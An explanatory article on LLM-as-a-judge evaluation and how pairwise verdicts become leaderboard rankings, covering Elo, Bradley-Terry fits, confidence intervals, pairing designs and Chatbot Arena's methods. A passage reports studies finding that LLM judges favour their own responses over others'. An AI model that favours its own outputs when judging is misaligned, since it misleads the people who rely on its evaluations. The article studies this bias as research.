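The best judges needed fewer verdicts than voters did to show which of two chatbots voters preferred. Han and Kim drew repeated samples of 25, 50 and 100 judgements for each of 23 pairs of chatbots with a fairly clear human preference. They found the smallest sample size that identified the voters' overall favourite at least 95% of the time.

| Source | 25 were enough | 50 or 100 were enough | Not reached |
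|---|---|---|---|
| Human votes | 15 pairs | 8 pairs | 0 pairs |
| Haiku | 22 | 0 | 1 |
| Flash-Lite | 22 | 0 | 1 |
| Sonnet | 14 | 3 | 6 |
| Opus | 14 | 1 | 8 |
| Luna | 3 | 4 | 16 |

Han and Kim conclude that where Haiku and Flash-Lite agree with voters, their verdicts are less noisy than single votes. This makes sense because thousands of visitors differ in taste and attention, while a model applies much the same standards every time. When the two models judged about 500 pairs three times in both orders, Flash-Lite always reached the same result and Haiku did so 94% of the time.

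But bias can also make a judge reach the voters' conclusion faster. Voters ranked a Google chatbot first and Anthropic's last, and both Haiku and Flash-Lite favoured Google's over Anthropic's more strongly than the voters did. If voters prefer one chatbot 60% of the time and a judge prefers it 75% of the time, the judge will need fewer verdicts to identify the favourite, though it will exaggerate the difference. With other chatbots, the same bias might favour the one voters like less.

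More verdicts don't help a judge whose bias goes against the voters, as the last column shows for Opus, Sonnet and Luna. Han and Kim recommend first collecting a small set of human votes to find out which judge suits the task. Their judging cost only about $157, so a developer could afford to try several judges. In July 2026, Arena itself began publishing automated scores as a stopgap for models that didn't yet have enough human votes.

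### Agreeing with people and being right

All these figures measure how well judges predict people's choices. Testing whether judges can recognise a correct answer requires questions where correctness doesn't depend on people's preferences. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 models on both kinds of task. They used 2,391 comparisons from MT-Bench, where the reference is human preference, and 350 from JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct. The table shows kappas for six of the models.

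| Judge | MT-Bench (preference) | JudgeBench (correctness) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.49 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.47 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| Minimax M2.7 | 0.43 | 0.72 |

Across all 21 models, the kappas ranged from 0.38 to 0.51 on MT-Bench and from 0.27 to 0.88 on JudgeBench. Between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, OpenAI's models improved greatly at finding the correct answer, but their results on MT-Bench barely changed. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench and second from last on JudgeBench.

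We would expect noisy labels to produce a narrow range like the one on MT-Bench. The 63% agreement between experts in 2023 corresponds to a kappa of about 0.45, in the middle of the models' range. The earlier calculation showed that unreliable labels can make an excellent judge and a mediocre one look alike. A model that catches more errors than GPT-4o did will gain little if the experts missed those errors or cared more about something else.

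Norman and colleagues warn that simple agreement makes judges look better than they are. On MT-Bench, the 21 models agreed with people 79% to 85% of the time, and the researchers attribute the gap between these figures and the kappas to chance agreement. Chance explains only part of the gap, because correcting 85% for a chance level of 50% gives a kappa of 0.70, not 0.5. The rest probably comes from ties, which are excluded from the agreement figures but seem to be included in the kappas. With a chance level of one third, a kappa of 0.48 corresponds to 65% agreement, almost exactly what Zheng and colleagues found for GPT-4 with ties included.

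A judge that repeats its verdicts can still be wrong. Qwen 3 8B nearly always repeated its verdicts on MT-Bench, with a reliability of 0.99 out of 1, yet it had the largest position bias of the 21 models and the third-lowest kappa on JudgeBench. Some judges were also less stable on JudgeBench, which has harder questions. Swapping the order of the answers changed 8% of Llama 3.3 70B's verdicts on MT-Bench and 25% on JudgeBench. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, however, were more stable on the harder questions. Norman and colleagues had turned off the built-in reasoning of several models, so those models might do better in normal use.

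The difference between agreement and correctness also matters when a judge prefers its own answers. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4's win rate was 10% higher when it was the judge than when people were, and Claude's was 25% higher, but they had too little data to say whether this was a real bias. In its 2026 analysis, Arena found that LLM judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than people prefer those responses. That is a bias if the standard is agreement with people, but if the standard is correctness, the judge might sometimes be right and the voters wrong.

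Suppose that a model answers 90% of questions correctly, its rival answers 60% correctly, and their errors are independent. Exactly one of them is right on 42% of questions, and in 86% of those cases it is the first model. If the first model judged these cases perfectly, it would therefore choose its own answer 86% of the time. Its self-preference is harmful when it chooses its own wrong answer over a correct one, which can happen only in the other 14%. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) used tasks with checkable answers to separate justified from harmful self-preference in this way. They found that models that answer better also tend to judge better.

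Some apparent self-preference may just be poor judgement, because a model that can't solve a problem may fail to recognise the right solution whoever wrote it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) took the quality of the judge into account and found that only 51% of earlier findings of self-preference remained statistically significant. But self-preference can't all be explained by a model's own answers being better. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on pairs of nearly equal quality and found that stronger models often favoured their own answers more than weaker models did.

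## How pairwise results become a global ranking

The simplest way to turn pairwise results into a ranking is to count wins. Elo ratings change after every comparison, while a Bradley-Terry fit uses all the results at once.

We can try each method on the same small example. A judge compares three new outputs, A, B and C, ten times per pair.

| Pair | Result |
|---|---|
| A against B | 7 to 3 |
| B against C | 7 to 3 |
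| A against C | 8 to 2 |

### Counting wins

If A wins 15 of its 20 comparisons, B wins 10 and C wins 5, ranking by wins gives the order A, B, C. When every pair is compared equally often, a Bradley-Terry fit always gives the same order, so win counts are enough for someone who only needs the order.

Win rates mislead when outputs face different opponents. Suppose a fourth output, D, meets only C and wins six times out of ten. Its 60% win rate would put it second, ahead of B on 50%. But B beat C seven times out of ten and also faced A, so D's higher win rate comes from facing easier opposition.

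### Updating after each comparison

Elo ratings take the strength of the opponent into account. Each output starts with the same rating, often 1000. Before A meets B, the ratings give A an expected score:

E(A) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R(B) − R(A)) / 400))

where R is a rating. After the comparison, A's rating changes by

change in R(A) = K × (S(A) − E(A))

where S(A) is 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and ½ for a tie, and K sets the size of the steps. B's rating changes by the same amount in the other direction.

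With K = 32, A gains 16 points for its first win over B, because its expected score was 0.5. A now has 1016 points and B has 984, so A's expected score rises to 0.55. A second win would add only 14.5 points, while a loss would subtract 17.5.

Each change depends on the ratings at that moment, so the same results in a different order give different final ratings. The table shows A's lead over B after their ten comparisons.

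| Order of results | Lead with K = 32 | Lead with K = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| A's seven wins, then its three losses | 43 | 14 |
| A's three losses, then its seven wins | 127 | 16 |

With K = 32, recent results count for more, so A ends with a much higher rating if its losses come first. Reducing K to 4 almost removes the effect of order, but the ratings barely change. A record of 7 to 3 implies a lead of about 147 points, and ten updates at K = 4 don't produce a lead close to that.

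Counting recent games more heavily makes sense for chess players, who improve and decline, but less sense for a finished essay or a language model whose weights no longer change. *Elo Uncovered* (2023) found that Elo ratings of language models were highly sensitive to the order of comparisons and to settings such as K. Levtsov and Ustalov (2025), in *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation*, avoided Elo because it depends on that order.

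### Fitting all the results at once

A Bradley-Terry fit starts from the whole table of results and looks for the latent qualities that best explain it. For any proposed qualities, the model's formula gives the chance that each output beats each other one. Multiplying the chances of all 30 results gives the *likelihood*:

L = P(A beats B)⁷ × P(B beats A)³ × P(B beats C)⁷ × P(C beats B)³ × P(A beats C)⁸ × P(C beats A)²

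For any number of outputs, programs usually work with the logarithm:

log L = Σ (times i beat j) × log P(i beats j)

The sum runs over every ordered pair of outputs. The fitted qualities are the ones that maximize L. The order of the comparisons doesn't matter, because a product is the same in any order.

At the best fit, each output's expected number of wins equals its actual number. If all three qualities were equal, the model would expect ten wins each. A has 15 and C has 5, so the program raises A and lowers C until

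10 × P(A beats B) + 10 × P(A beats C) = 15

B won half its comparisons, losing to A as often as it beat C, so its score is midway between theirs. The solution is 0.76 for A, 0 for B and −0.76 for C.

| | Observed | Predicted by the fit |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 70% | 68% |
| B beats C | 70% | 68% |
| A beats C | 80% | 82% |

The predictions don't match exactly because the model has only two gaps to fit three win rates. If A beat B and B beat C exactly 70% of the time, A would have to beat C 84% of the time. The observed figure was 80%, so the fitted gaps are a compromise. The 30 results are about 35 times as likely under these qualities as they would be if the three outputs were equally good.

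The fit also corrects the mistake about D. Because D won six in ten comparisons with C, its score is 0.41 higher than C's. That places D at −0.35, below B. The model predicts that D would beat B only 41% of the time, although the two were never compared directly.

Each Elo update is a small step towards a better fit, based on one result. Arena notes that ratings updated this way never settle, which is useful when quality is changing but a drawback when it isn't. The fitted ratings settle as results accumulate, but if a company changes the model behind a name without announcing it, the fit averages the old and new versions.

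The fit has no best value for the quality of an output that never loses. If A had won all 20 comparisons, raising its quality would always increase the likelihood. Programs often avoid this problem by penalizing extreme qualities. The unbeaten output then gets a finite rating, but its lead depends partly on the size of the penalty.

### What the ratings mean

We convert Bradley-Terry qualities to Elo points by multiplying them by 400 / ln 10, or about 174. *JudgeArena* (2026) does this when it estimates the ratings of 20 language models from an LLM judge's verdicts. A's lead over B is 0.756 before rounding, which becomes 131 points. If we set the average to 1000, A has 1131, B has 1000 and C has 869.

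As with latent qualities, only the differences between ratings are meaningful, so the average of 1000 is arbitrary. Because the average is fixed, adding an output can change all the other ratings. If we add one rated 400 points below C, A's rating rises from 1131 to 1264, although A is no better than before.

An *anchor* prevents this by fixing the rating of one item. An old version of Chatbot Arena's code fixed the model llama-13b at 800 points and rated the others relative to it. This keeps ratings comparable when other models are added or removed. It doesn't show whether a model rated 1100 is good enough for a particular job, which requires an anchor of known quality, such as the barely passing essay in an earlier example.

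An anchor also can't make the gaps between ratings independent of the opponents. If the Bradley-Terry model were exactly right, A's lead over B would be the same, apart from noise, whichever other outputs were compared. But language models have particular strengths, and each one's rating is an average over the opponents and questions it happened to get. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), an update from the research group that then ran the site, reported 1201 points for the March version of GPT-4 and 1152 for the June version, a gap that implies a 57% win rate for the March version. People may have preferred the older version, or the gap may have arisen because that version was removed from the site before many newer models were added. The visitors and their questions may also have changed. LMSYS brought the March version back to collect new votes, and its early results remained strong.

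The mix of questions can matter even more. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo compare answers from GPT-4 and Llama 2 on only 30 questions per topic. GPT-4 won 96.7% of the comparisons about programming games in Python and 53.3% of those about films. Those rates imply leads of roughly 585 and 23 rating points, so a single rating for each model would describe neither topic well.

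A rating based on wins also barely reflects rare, severe failures. Levtsov and Ustalov added long random strings to 5% of some programs' outputs. Two measures of distance from the correct text ranked most of these programs near the bottom, but the Bradley-Terry ranking changed little. A program loses some comparisons for each ruined output, but it would lose as many if the damage were slight but visible.

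### Ties

A tie usually counts as half a win and half a loss. If A beat B five times, lost once and tied four times, the fitted ratings would be the same as if A had won seven times and lost three. Ten ties would also give the same ratings as five wins each, although ten ties suggest that the two outputs are similar, while an even split of wins may reflect real disagreement about which is better.

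Chatbot Arena's voters could also choose "both are bad", but the old code on Hugging Face counted this as an ordinary tie. A vote that both answers were bad therefore had the same effect on the ratings as a vote that both were good.

In 1967, P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper extended the Bradley-Terry model with a parameter for how large a difference must seem before a judge names a winner. The extended model uses ties as evidence in their own right. But counting a tie as half a win for each output is often good enough for a ranking. When Levtsov and Ustalov added ties to simulated comparisons, the rankings were still reliable with a large share of ties, though they required more comparisons.

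### Intervals and shared ranks

Thirty comparisons are too few to be sure of the order in our example. Under the standard large-sample formula, the 95% confidence interval extends more than 100 points either side of each rating.

| Output | Rating | 95% interval | Best rank | Worst rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1131 | 1012 to 1251 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 1000 | 891 to 1109 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 869 | 749 to 988 | 2 | 3 |

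The last two columns use the rule that Arena applies to its leaderboards:

best rank = 1 + number of others whose lower limit is above this one's upper limit

worst rank = 1 + number of others whose upper limit is above this one's lower limit

A's interval lies entirely above C's, but B's overlaps both. Chiang and colleagues ranked models by the first formula alone, which would put A and B joint first and C second. Arena now gives each model a unique place based on its rating and shows the range of possible ranks beside it. The unique place is easier to read, but a reader who ignores the range may think a one-point lead is meaningful.

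Checking whether two outputs' intervals overlap is a cautious test, because they can overlap even when the interval for the difference in ratings excludes zero. The difference between A and B is 131 ± 195, a smaller margin than the 228 we would get by adding the margins of their separate ratings (119 and 109). Here neither test establishes which output ranks higher. With 100 comparisons per pair and the same proportions, the difference would be 131 ± 62, and A would be clearly ahead.

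Neighbours on a real leaderboard can be much closer than that. In December 2023, Claude Instant 1 had 1108 points on Chatbot Arena, Tulu 2 had 1105 and Yi had 1102. A three-point lead means winning 50.4% of the time. By the formula for close pairs, establishing such a lead would take about 50,000 direct votes, but Tulu 2 had 2,922 votes against all its opponents combined. Giving these three models the same rank is more accurate than giving them different ones.

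The top place can also depend on very few votes. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* describes a method for finding the votes that matter most to a ranking. The lead on Chatbot Arena was so narrow that removing 0.003% of the votes, chosen this way, changed the leader. Removing the same number at random would rarely have this effect.

One way to calculate the intervals is the *bootstrap*, in which a program draws many random samples from the votes, fits the Bradley-Terry model to each and measures how much the ratings vary. Chiang and colleagues preferred a formula called the sandwich estimator, which gave narrower intervals in large samples and still works when the Bradley-Terry model is only approximately right. They also widened the intervals to allow for the number of models being ranked. With 50 models and ordinary 95% intervals, two or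 three intervals would miss the true ratings on average, and each miss could put a model in the wrong place in the ranking.

### Which pairs to compare

We can draw a set of comparisons as a graph, with a dot for each output and a line between any two that were compared. A global ranking requires the graph to be *connected*, meaning that we can get from any dot to any other along the lines. If A is compared only with B, and C only with D, we can't tell from the results whether A is better than C.

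Connected graphs can still differ greatly in how accurate their ratings are. The table shows the typical error in a rating, calculated from the large-sample formula, after 5,000 comparisons of 100 outputs of nearly equal quality.

| Design | Different pairs | Typical error in Elo points |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair | 4,950 | 34 |
| Each output with 10 others, chosen at random | 500 | 37 |
| One central output with each of the others | 99 | 48 |
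| Two groups of 50, joined by a single pair | 2,451 | 129 |
| A chain, each output with the next | 99 | 200 |

Using only a tenth of the pairs adds about three points of error if the links are well spread. The chain is inaccurate because the gap between its two ends is the sum of 99 estimates, each with its own error.

The two groups do badly for a different reason. The judge compares every pair within each group, so the order inside a group is fairly reliable. But the single pair that joins the groups gets only about two of the 5,000 comparisons, and if the same item wins both, the estimated gap between the groups becomes infinite. The same problem arises when someone compares this year's essays with one another and last year's with one another, then links the years through one pair. Reassigning a few hundred comparisons to pairs with one item from each group would largely fix it.

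Shah and colleagues proved the general version in a 2015 paper. With d outputs and n comparisons, the total squared error of the best designs grows in proportion to d²/n. The complete graph, the star (one central output compared with each of the others) and well-linked sparse graphs called *expanders* all achieve this rate. For a chain, a ring or two groups joined by one link, the error grows at least as fast as d³/n in the worst case, so the gap between these designs and the best ones widens as the number of outputs grows. In the researchers' simulations, the complete and star graphs also had the smallest errors, and the chain and the two groups had the largest.

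A star is convenient because a new output needs to be compared only with the central one. The central output should be of middling quality, because comparisons between close outputs measure gaps in quality better. The information in a verdict is proportional to p × (1 − p), where p is the chance that one side wins. If the central output wins 98% of the time, each verdict carries only about a thirteenth as much information as one between equals, so the strongest model available is a poor choice for the centre.

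### Choosing pairs as results come in

*Adaptive* pairing uses earlier results to decide what to compare next. One approach, similar to a sorting program, compares every output with one chosen output, splits them into a better group and a worse group, and repeats the process within each group. Levtsov and Ustalov cite work showing that this kind of method can find a good ranking of n outputs with a number of comparisons proportional to n log n, far fewer than comparing every pair would require.

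Chiang and colleagues designed a rule for Chatbot Arena that favours the pairs about which another vote would teach the most. The chance of choosing a pair is proportional to

s / √n − s / √(n + 1)

where n is the number of votes it already has and s measures how much those votes vary. The expression is the amount by which one more vote should shrink the uncertainty. If two pairs have equally variable votes, a pair with four votes is about 100 times as likely to come up as one with 100 votes.

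In a simulation based on more than 200,000 real votes, adaptive pairing needed 4,400 votes to estimate the win rate of each pair to a given precision, while random pairing needed 6,800. Adaptive pairing helped less with estimating the models' ratings, which took 16,400 votes instead of 17,200, only 5% fewer. The choice of pairs matters less for ratings because they already pool information from every opponent. The simulated votes followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly, which real votes don't.

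*Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (2026) used adaptive pairing to rank 229 acts by language models' moral choices. Each run had 1,717 comparisons, about 15 per act, out of 26,106 possible pairs. The program chose pairs in small rounds, based on the current ratings and how often each act had appeared. Every act had appeared within the first 132 comparisons, but later on 16 to 20% of the comparisons repeated an earlier pair. The study used Elo, so the ratings also depend on the order of the comparisons. Fitting a Bradley-Terry model to the same choices at the end would have removed that dependence without requiring more judgements.

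Adaptive pairing can also inflate reliability figures, as it does for comparative judgement in schools. A safer plan is to choose most pairs at random and use adaptive pairing for the rest, such as pairs near a pass mark.

### How Chatbot Arena's method changed

Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Chatbot Arena*, ranked the site's first nine models with Elo. The ratings varied considerably, and no value of K kept them stable while also letting new models rise quickly. The team first tried to solve this by shuffling the votes into 1,000 different orders and combining the results. This gave stable ratings, but the intervals were too wide because they included variation caused only by the shuffling.

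In December 2023, LMSYS switched from Elo to a Bradley-Terry fit. It had every vote on file and most of its models never changed, so it didn't need a method designed for chess, where players' skill changes and games are played all over the world. The average ratings and the ranking stayed almost the same. The main improvement was in the confidence intervals, which became visibly wider for new models with few votes.

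A fit can still mislead if some models have far more votes than others. According to the University of Michigan (2025), Bradley-Terry rankings could be accurate, but only when each model had the same number of comparisons. Its researchers got the most consistent results from Glicko, a relative of Elo that also tracks how uncertain each rating is. This is a good reason to distrust a new model's high rank, but a weaker reason to abandon the fit, since proper intervals also show that a model with few votes has an uncertain rating.

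Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that, since July 2025, the site has also adjusted for uneven numbers of battles by weighting each vote in inverse proportion to how often its two models meet. If GPT-4 meets one rival 900 times and another 100 times, each vote in the second pairing counts nine times as much. This makes the ratings depend less on how the site chose its pairs. But votes on rare pairs have more influence, so the intervals are wider and more models tie.

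Arena now picks most public models with equal probability, but shows new and leading ones more often. Under the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a model needs at least 1,000 votes before Arena lists it. Arena still includes votes on retired models when it fits the ranking. If two current models were never compared with each other but were both compared with the same retired model, those votes help to rank them relative to each other.

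The fit can also estimate some biases along with the ratings. In March 2026, Arena began turning 10% of its ordinary chats into battles between two models. Voters in these battles favoured the model on the left, and also had a preference for models made by the same company as the one they had just been talking to. Arena added a term for each effect:

log-odds that the left model wins = gap + left-hand advantage + same-company advantage

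The last term applies only when one of the models has that advantage. The program estimates all three parts from the votes, then reports only the qualities. This works for biases that someone has noticed and can record, such as a preference for one side of the screen.

In *Who can we trust?*, Qian, Sun and colleagues extend the model to panels of LLM judges by estimating each judge's reliability, so that more reliable judges have more influence on the ranking. The method needs no human labels, and on several sets of texts it did better than averaging across the judges. Without labels, though, it cannot detect a preference that all the judges share.

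### Ranking essays with an LLM judge

The items in *LCES* are essays rather than chatbots. A chatbot can collect thousands of votes because it can answer thousands of questions, but each essay is a single text, and there may be hundreds of them.

The researchers drew 5,000 random pairs of essays, had an LLM judge each pair in both orders, and counted contradictory verdicts as ties. They then trained a small neural network, RankNet, to predict an essay's quality score from a numerical summary of its text, rather than fitting a separate score for each essay. RankNet turns two scores into a win probability with the same formula as Bradley-Terry, but it can also learn that essays with similar summaries tend to have similar quality.

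With GPT-4o as the judge, RankNet's scores matched human scores better than Elo's or Bradley-Terry's at every number of comparisons from 50 to 10,000. RankNet has an advantage with few comparisons because it can use the text to estimate the quality of essays that were never compared, while Elo and Bradley-Terry have no information about them. In one of the two collections, most essay sets had between 157 and 180 essays, so 50 comparisons, which can involve at most 100 essays, would leave some out and couldn't form a connected graph.

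RankNet can score new essays without further comparisons, whereas Elo and Bradley-Terry would need new comparisons for each one. When trained on comparisons of 90% of the essays, RankNet scored the remaining 10% almost as well as when those essays were compared too. Its average weighted kappa with human scores was 0.629 instead of 0.630 on one collection, and 0.641 instead of 0.658 on the other. However, it may score an unusual essay wrongly by giving it the score of the essays it resembles.

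To turn latent qualities into marks, the researchers stretched them to fill the scale, as Huang and Zhou did with their Elo ratings:

mark = bottom mark + (quality − lowest quality) / (highest quality − lowest quality) × (top mark − bottom mark)

On a scale from 1 to 5, our outputs A, B and C would get 5, 3 and 1, even if all three were excellent. The researchers acknowledge that the marks may be wrong if the set contains no very good or very bad essays, although the ranking would not change. A teacher could avoid this by using a few hand-marked essays as anchors.

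## Which judging errors change a ranking

Judges make most of their mistakes on pairs of outputs that are close in quality, and most of those mistakes distort a global ranking only slightly. One wrong verdict on a pair that is far apart in quality can distort the ranking as much as several wrong verdicts on close pairs.

Suppose six outputs, A (best) to F (worst), are evenly spaced in quality, and a judge compares every pair once. The table shows each output's wins under a perfect judge and under two judges who each get five of the 15 pairs wrong. Judge 1 prefers the worse output in every pair of neighbours (A and B, B and C, and so on). Judge 2 wrongly prefers D, E and F to A, and F to B and C.

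| Output | Perfect judge | Judge 1 (wrong on neighbours) | Judge 2 (wrong on far pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| D | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| E | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| F | 0 | 1 | 3 |

Both judges are right on 67% of pairs. Judge 1's ranking has two ties but puts no pair in the wrong order, while judge 2's ranking puts the worst output above the best.

Judge 1's mistakes mostly cancel out. B wrongly beats A but also wrongly loses to C, so its total doesn't change. The net effect is that A loses a win and F gains one, the same as if the judge had made a single wrong verdict on A against F.

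Brocai and Becker express the cost of an error through the Bradley-Terry likelihood:

log P(better output wins) − log P(worse output wins) = gap

Reversing a verdict therefore lowers the log-likelihood of the true qualities by the size of the gap. An error at a gap of 3 lowers it 30 times as much as an error at a gap of 0.1. In the example, if neighbours are one unit apart, five errors at a gap of 1 lower it as much as one error at a gap of 5.

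Errors on close pairs can still change the order of neighbouring outputs. If judge 1 had reversed only A and B, B would have come first. Errors on far pairs bring the top and bottom of the ranking closer together.

### Equal agreement, unequal rankings

Brocai and Becker tested the argument with simulated judges. They drew the outputs' qualities from a bell curve and generated human verdicts with the Bradley-Terry model. Every judge matched the human verdict on exactly 60% of pairs, but some judges' disagreements were spread evenly and others' fell mainly on pairs far apart in quality. The rankings became much less accurate as the disagreements moved to those pairs, even though those judges did better on close pairs.

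The differences were smaller when the judges agreed with people more often, since all the rankings were then close to correct. They also shrank when judges guessed on close pairs instead of actively choosing the wrong output. Even so, a developer who knows only that a judge agrees with people 60% of the time can't tell whether its ranking will be accurate.

The researchers then tested six small language models on two sets of 200 texts. One set held texts that teachers had compared for readability, and the other held student essays that human raters had scored from 1 to 6. The models judged each pair in both orders. The table shows the readability results, where "close" pairs are the quarter with the smallest gaps in human ratings and "far" pairs are the quarter with the largest.

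| Judge | Order consistency, all pairs | Close pairs | Far pairs | Rank correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 57% | 96% | 0.83 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 80% | 66% | 96% | 0.83 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 84% | 73% | 97% | 0.79 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 79% | 70% | 92% | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 78% | 72% | 90% | 0.69 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 22% | 9% | 46% | 0.68 |

Gemma 3 4B chose the same text in both orders only 22% of the time, and in nearly all the other pairs it picked whichever text came first. Counting those contradictory verdicts as ties removed most of the damage to the ranking. About half of its consistent verdicts were on the quarter of pairs whose texts were furthest apart in quality, and they were enough to produce a ranking almost as accurate as GPT-5.4 nano's.

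Across both sets of texts, order consistency on far pairs had a rank correlation of 0.90 with ranking accuracy. The correlations for close pairs (0.25) and for all pairs together (0.56) were not statistically significant.

These correlations use only 12 data points, two for each model. A rough 95% interval for the 0.25 correlation runs from −0.4 to 0.7, so consistency on close pairs could still be a useful sign of a good judge. The evidence that consistency on far pairs matters is stronger, but it comes from small models judging educational texts and may not apply to chatbot answers.

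### Cycles and chains broken by ties

A ranking assumes *transitivity*: if A beats B and B beats C, A should beat C. Verdicts can break this rule in several ways:

- In a true cycle, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.
- In a mixed chain, A beats B and B beats C, but A and C tie.
- In a chain of ties, A ties with B and B ties with C, but A beats C.

The last case can be reasonable. If a judge can't detect differences smaller than half a point, and A is 0.4 points better than B, which is 0.4 points better than C, the judge should call A and B a tie, call B and C a tie, and still prefer A to C because they are 0.8 points apart.

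Noise alone can produce true cycles, although they look more serious. If three outputs are equally good and a judge picks each winner by coin flip, the verdicts form a cycle 25% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the chance is 13% when adjacent outputs are one unit apart and less than 0.5% when they are three units apart. An occasional cycle among close outputs is therefore not evidence that the judge's preferences are incoherent.

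*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) measured these failures with two older judges. Each judge compared chatbots' answers to the same instruction in both orders. The researchers averaged the judge's probabilities across the two orders, so even a tiny lean counted as a preference. GPT-4-Turbo broke transitivity on 4.0% of instructions when the three chatbots clearly differed in quality and on 8.5% when they were similar. GPT-3.5-Turbo did so on 21 to 23% of instructions in every case, close to the rate for coin flips.

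Position bias explains part of this intransitivity. On more than 96% of instructions, the order of the answers changed at least one of GPT-3.5-Turbo's three verdicts. But GPT-4-Turbo sometimes broke transitivity even when order changed none of its verdicts. Xu and colleagues suggest that when answers are close, its criteria may produce circular preferences, as in rock-paper-scissors. For example, it might prefer A to B for accuracy, B to C for clarity, and C to A for detail.

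The failures largely disappeared when the researchers averaged over instructions. With GPT-4-Turbo as a judge, the overall win rates of 20 chatbots contained no true cycles, but they did have smaller inconsistencies. GPT-4-Turbo's own answers won half the time against GPT-4o's, and GPT-4o's won 68% of the time against Claude 3 Opus's, so GPT-4-Turbo's answers should also have beaten Claude's 68% of the time, but they won 72%.

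Small inconsistencies matter when a leaderboard compares every chatbot with a single baseline, as the AlpacaEval benchmark does. Xu and colleagues used each of 20 chatbots as the baseline in turn, and only 20% of the chatbots kept the same place in every ranking. They then compared every chatbot with every other and fitted a Bradley-Terry model. Twenty chatbots make 190 pairs, so we can convert the study's Kendall correlations with Chatbot Arena's human ranking into the number of pairs that the two rankings order differently.

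| | Single baseline | Every pair compared |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | 35 | 30 |
| Adjusted for answer length | 17 | 13 |

In this test, a shared bias, the judge's preference for long answers, caused far more ranking errors than the choice of baseline did. Adjusting for that preference corrected 17 or 18 pairs, while comparing every pair corrected four or five.

The newer models in Brocai and Becker's study produced essentially no true cycles on either set of texts (0.0% of triples for every judge). Mixed chains made up at most 4.9% of triples, and chains of ties 4% to 29%. The results differ from the earlier study's partly because Brocai and Becker counted contradictory verdicts as ties, so a cycle required the judge to make the same choice in both orders on all three pairs. They also cite *TrustJudge* (2026), which traces 85–90% of transitivity failures to ties. Current evidence suggests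 that most transitivity failures also result from indecision on close pairs.

### When every pair is close

The top models on a leaderboard may all be of similar quality. Close pairs then decide the order, so judging errors on them matter more than they would in a ranking that also had pairs far apart in quality.

*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that the highest-ranked model on Arena's mathematics leaderboard in October 2026 could have belonged anywhere from 1st to 29th. The top five models had an average of 27 possible ranks each.

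*Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) simulates using 500 LLM verdicts to place a new model among ten existing ones. The method found the exact place 85% of the time when neighbouring models were 0.4 units apart, but only 41% of the time when they were 0.1 apart.

Brocai and Becker accept that close pairs will matter more as judges improve and developers compare models of nearly equal ability. They recommend choosing questions that produce answers of widely different quality. If every model answers a question well, or every model answers it badly, all the pairs are close, so harder questions help only if some models can answer them.

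### Bias that more votes can't remove

Extra verdicts reduce noise but not bias, so a bias on close pairs can make the wrong order look more and more certain.

Suppose A is better than B by 0.1 in log-odds, but the judge favours B's style by 0.3. The judge's log-odds for A are then 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2, so A wins only 45% of the time. If A is better by 1 instead, the log-odds are 0.7 and A wins 67% of the time. The table shows how often a majority of independent verdicts favours A.

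| Verdicts | Gap 0.1, no bias | Gap 0.1, bias 0.3 | Gap 1, bias 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 45% | 67% |
| 101 | 69% | 16% | Over 99.9% |
| 1,001 | 94% | 0.1% | Over 99.9% |

With a gap of 1, the bias makes A's lead look smaller but doesn't change the order. With a gap of 0.1, collecting more verdicts makes the result worse, as may have happened with three of the judges in Han and Kim's study.

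The size of gap that a bias can reverse also depends on how strongly the judge responds to quality. Zhou and colleagues use a model in which

judge's log-odds = sensitivity × human gap + style bias

A judge's sensitivity is 1 if it responds to quality as strongly as people do. At a sensitivity of 0.5, a style bias of 0.3 can reverse the order of any two outputs whose human-judged quality differs by less than 0.6.

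A bias that affects every output equally does not change the ranking. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) considers a judge that passes 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones. If two models are right 50% and 55% of the time, the judge will pass 60% and 63% of their answers. Both figures are too high, but the order is right. If the first model sounds more confident and the judge passes 40% of its wrong answers, its pass rate rises to 65% and it wrongly ranks first.

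Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that a judge can reverse a ranking completely. For example, a judge might answer 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, while model X answers the same 80 and ten more correctly, and model Y answers the same 80 and 15 more. If the judge marks both models against its own answers, it agrees with X on the 80 questions and on the ten that they both get wrong, so X scores 90. Y shares only five of the judge's mistakes, so it scores 85 and ranks below X, even though it answers more questions correctly.

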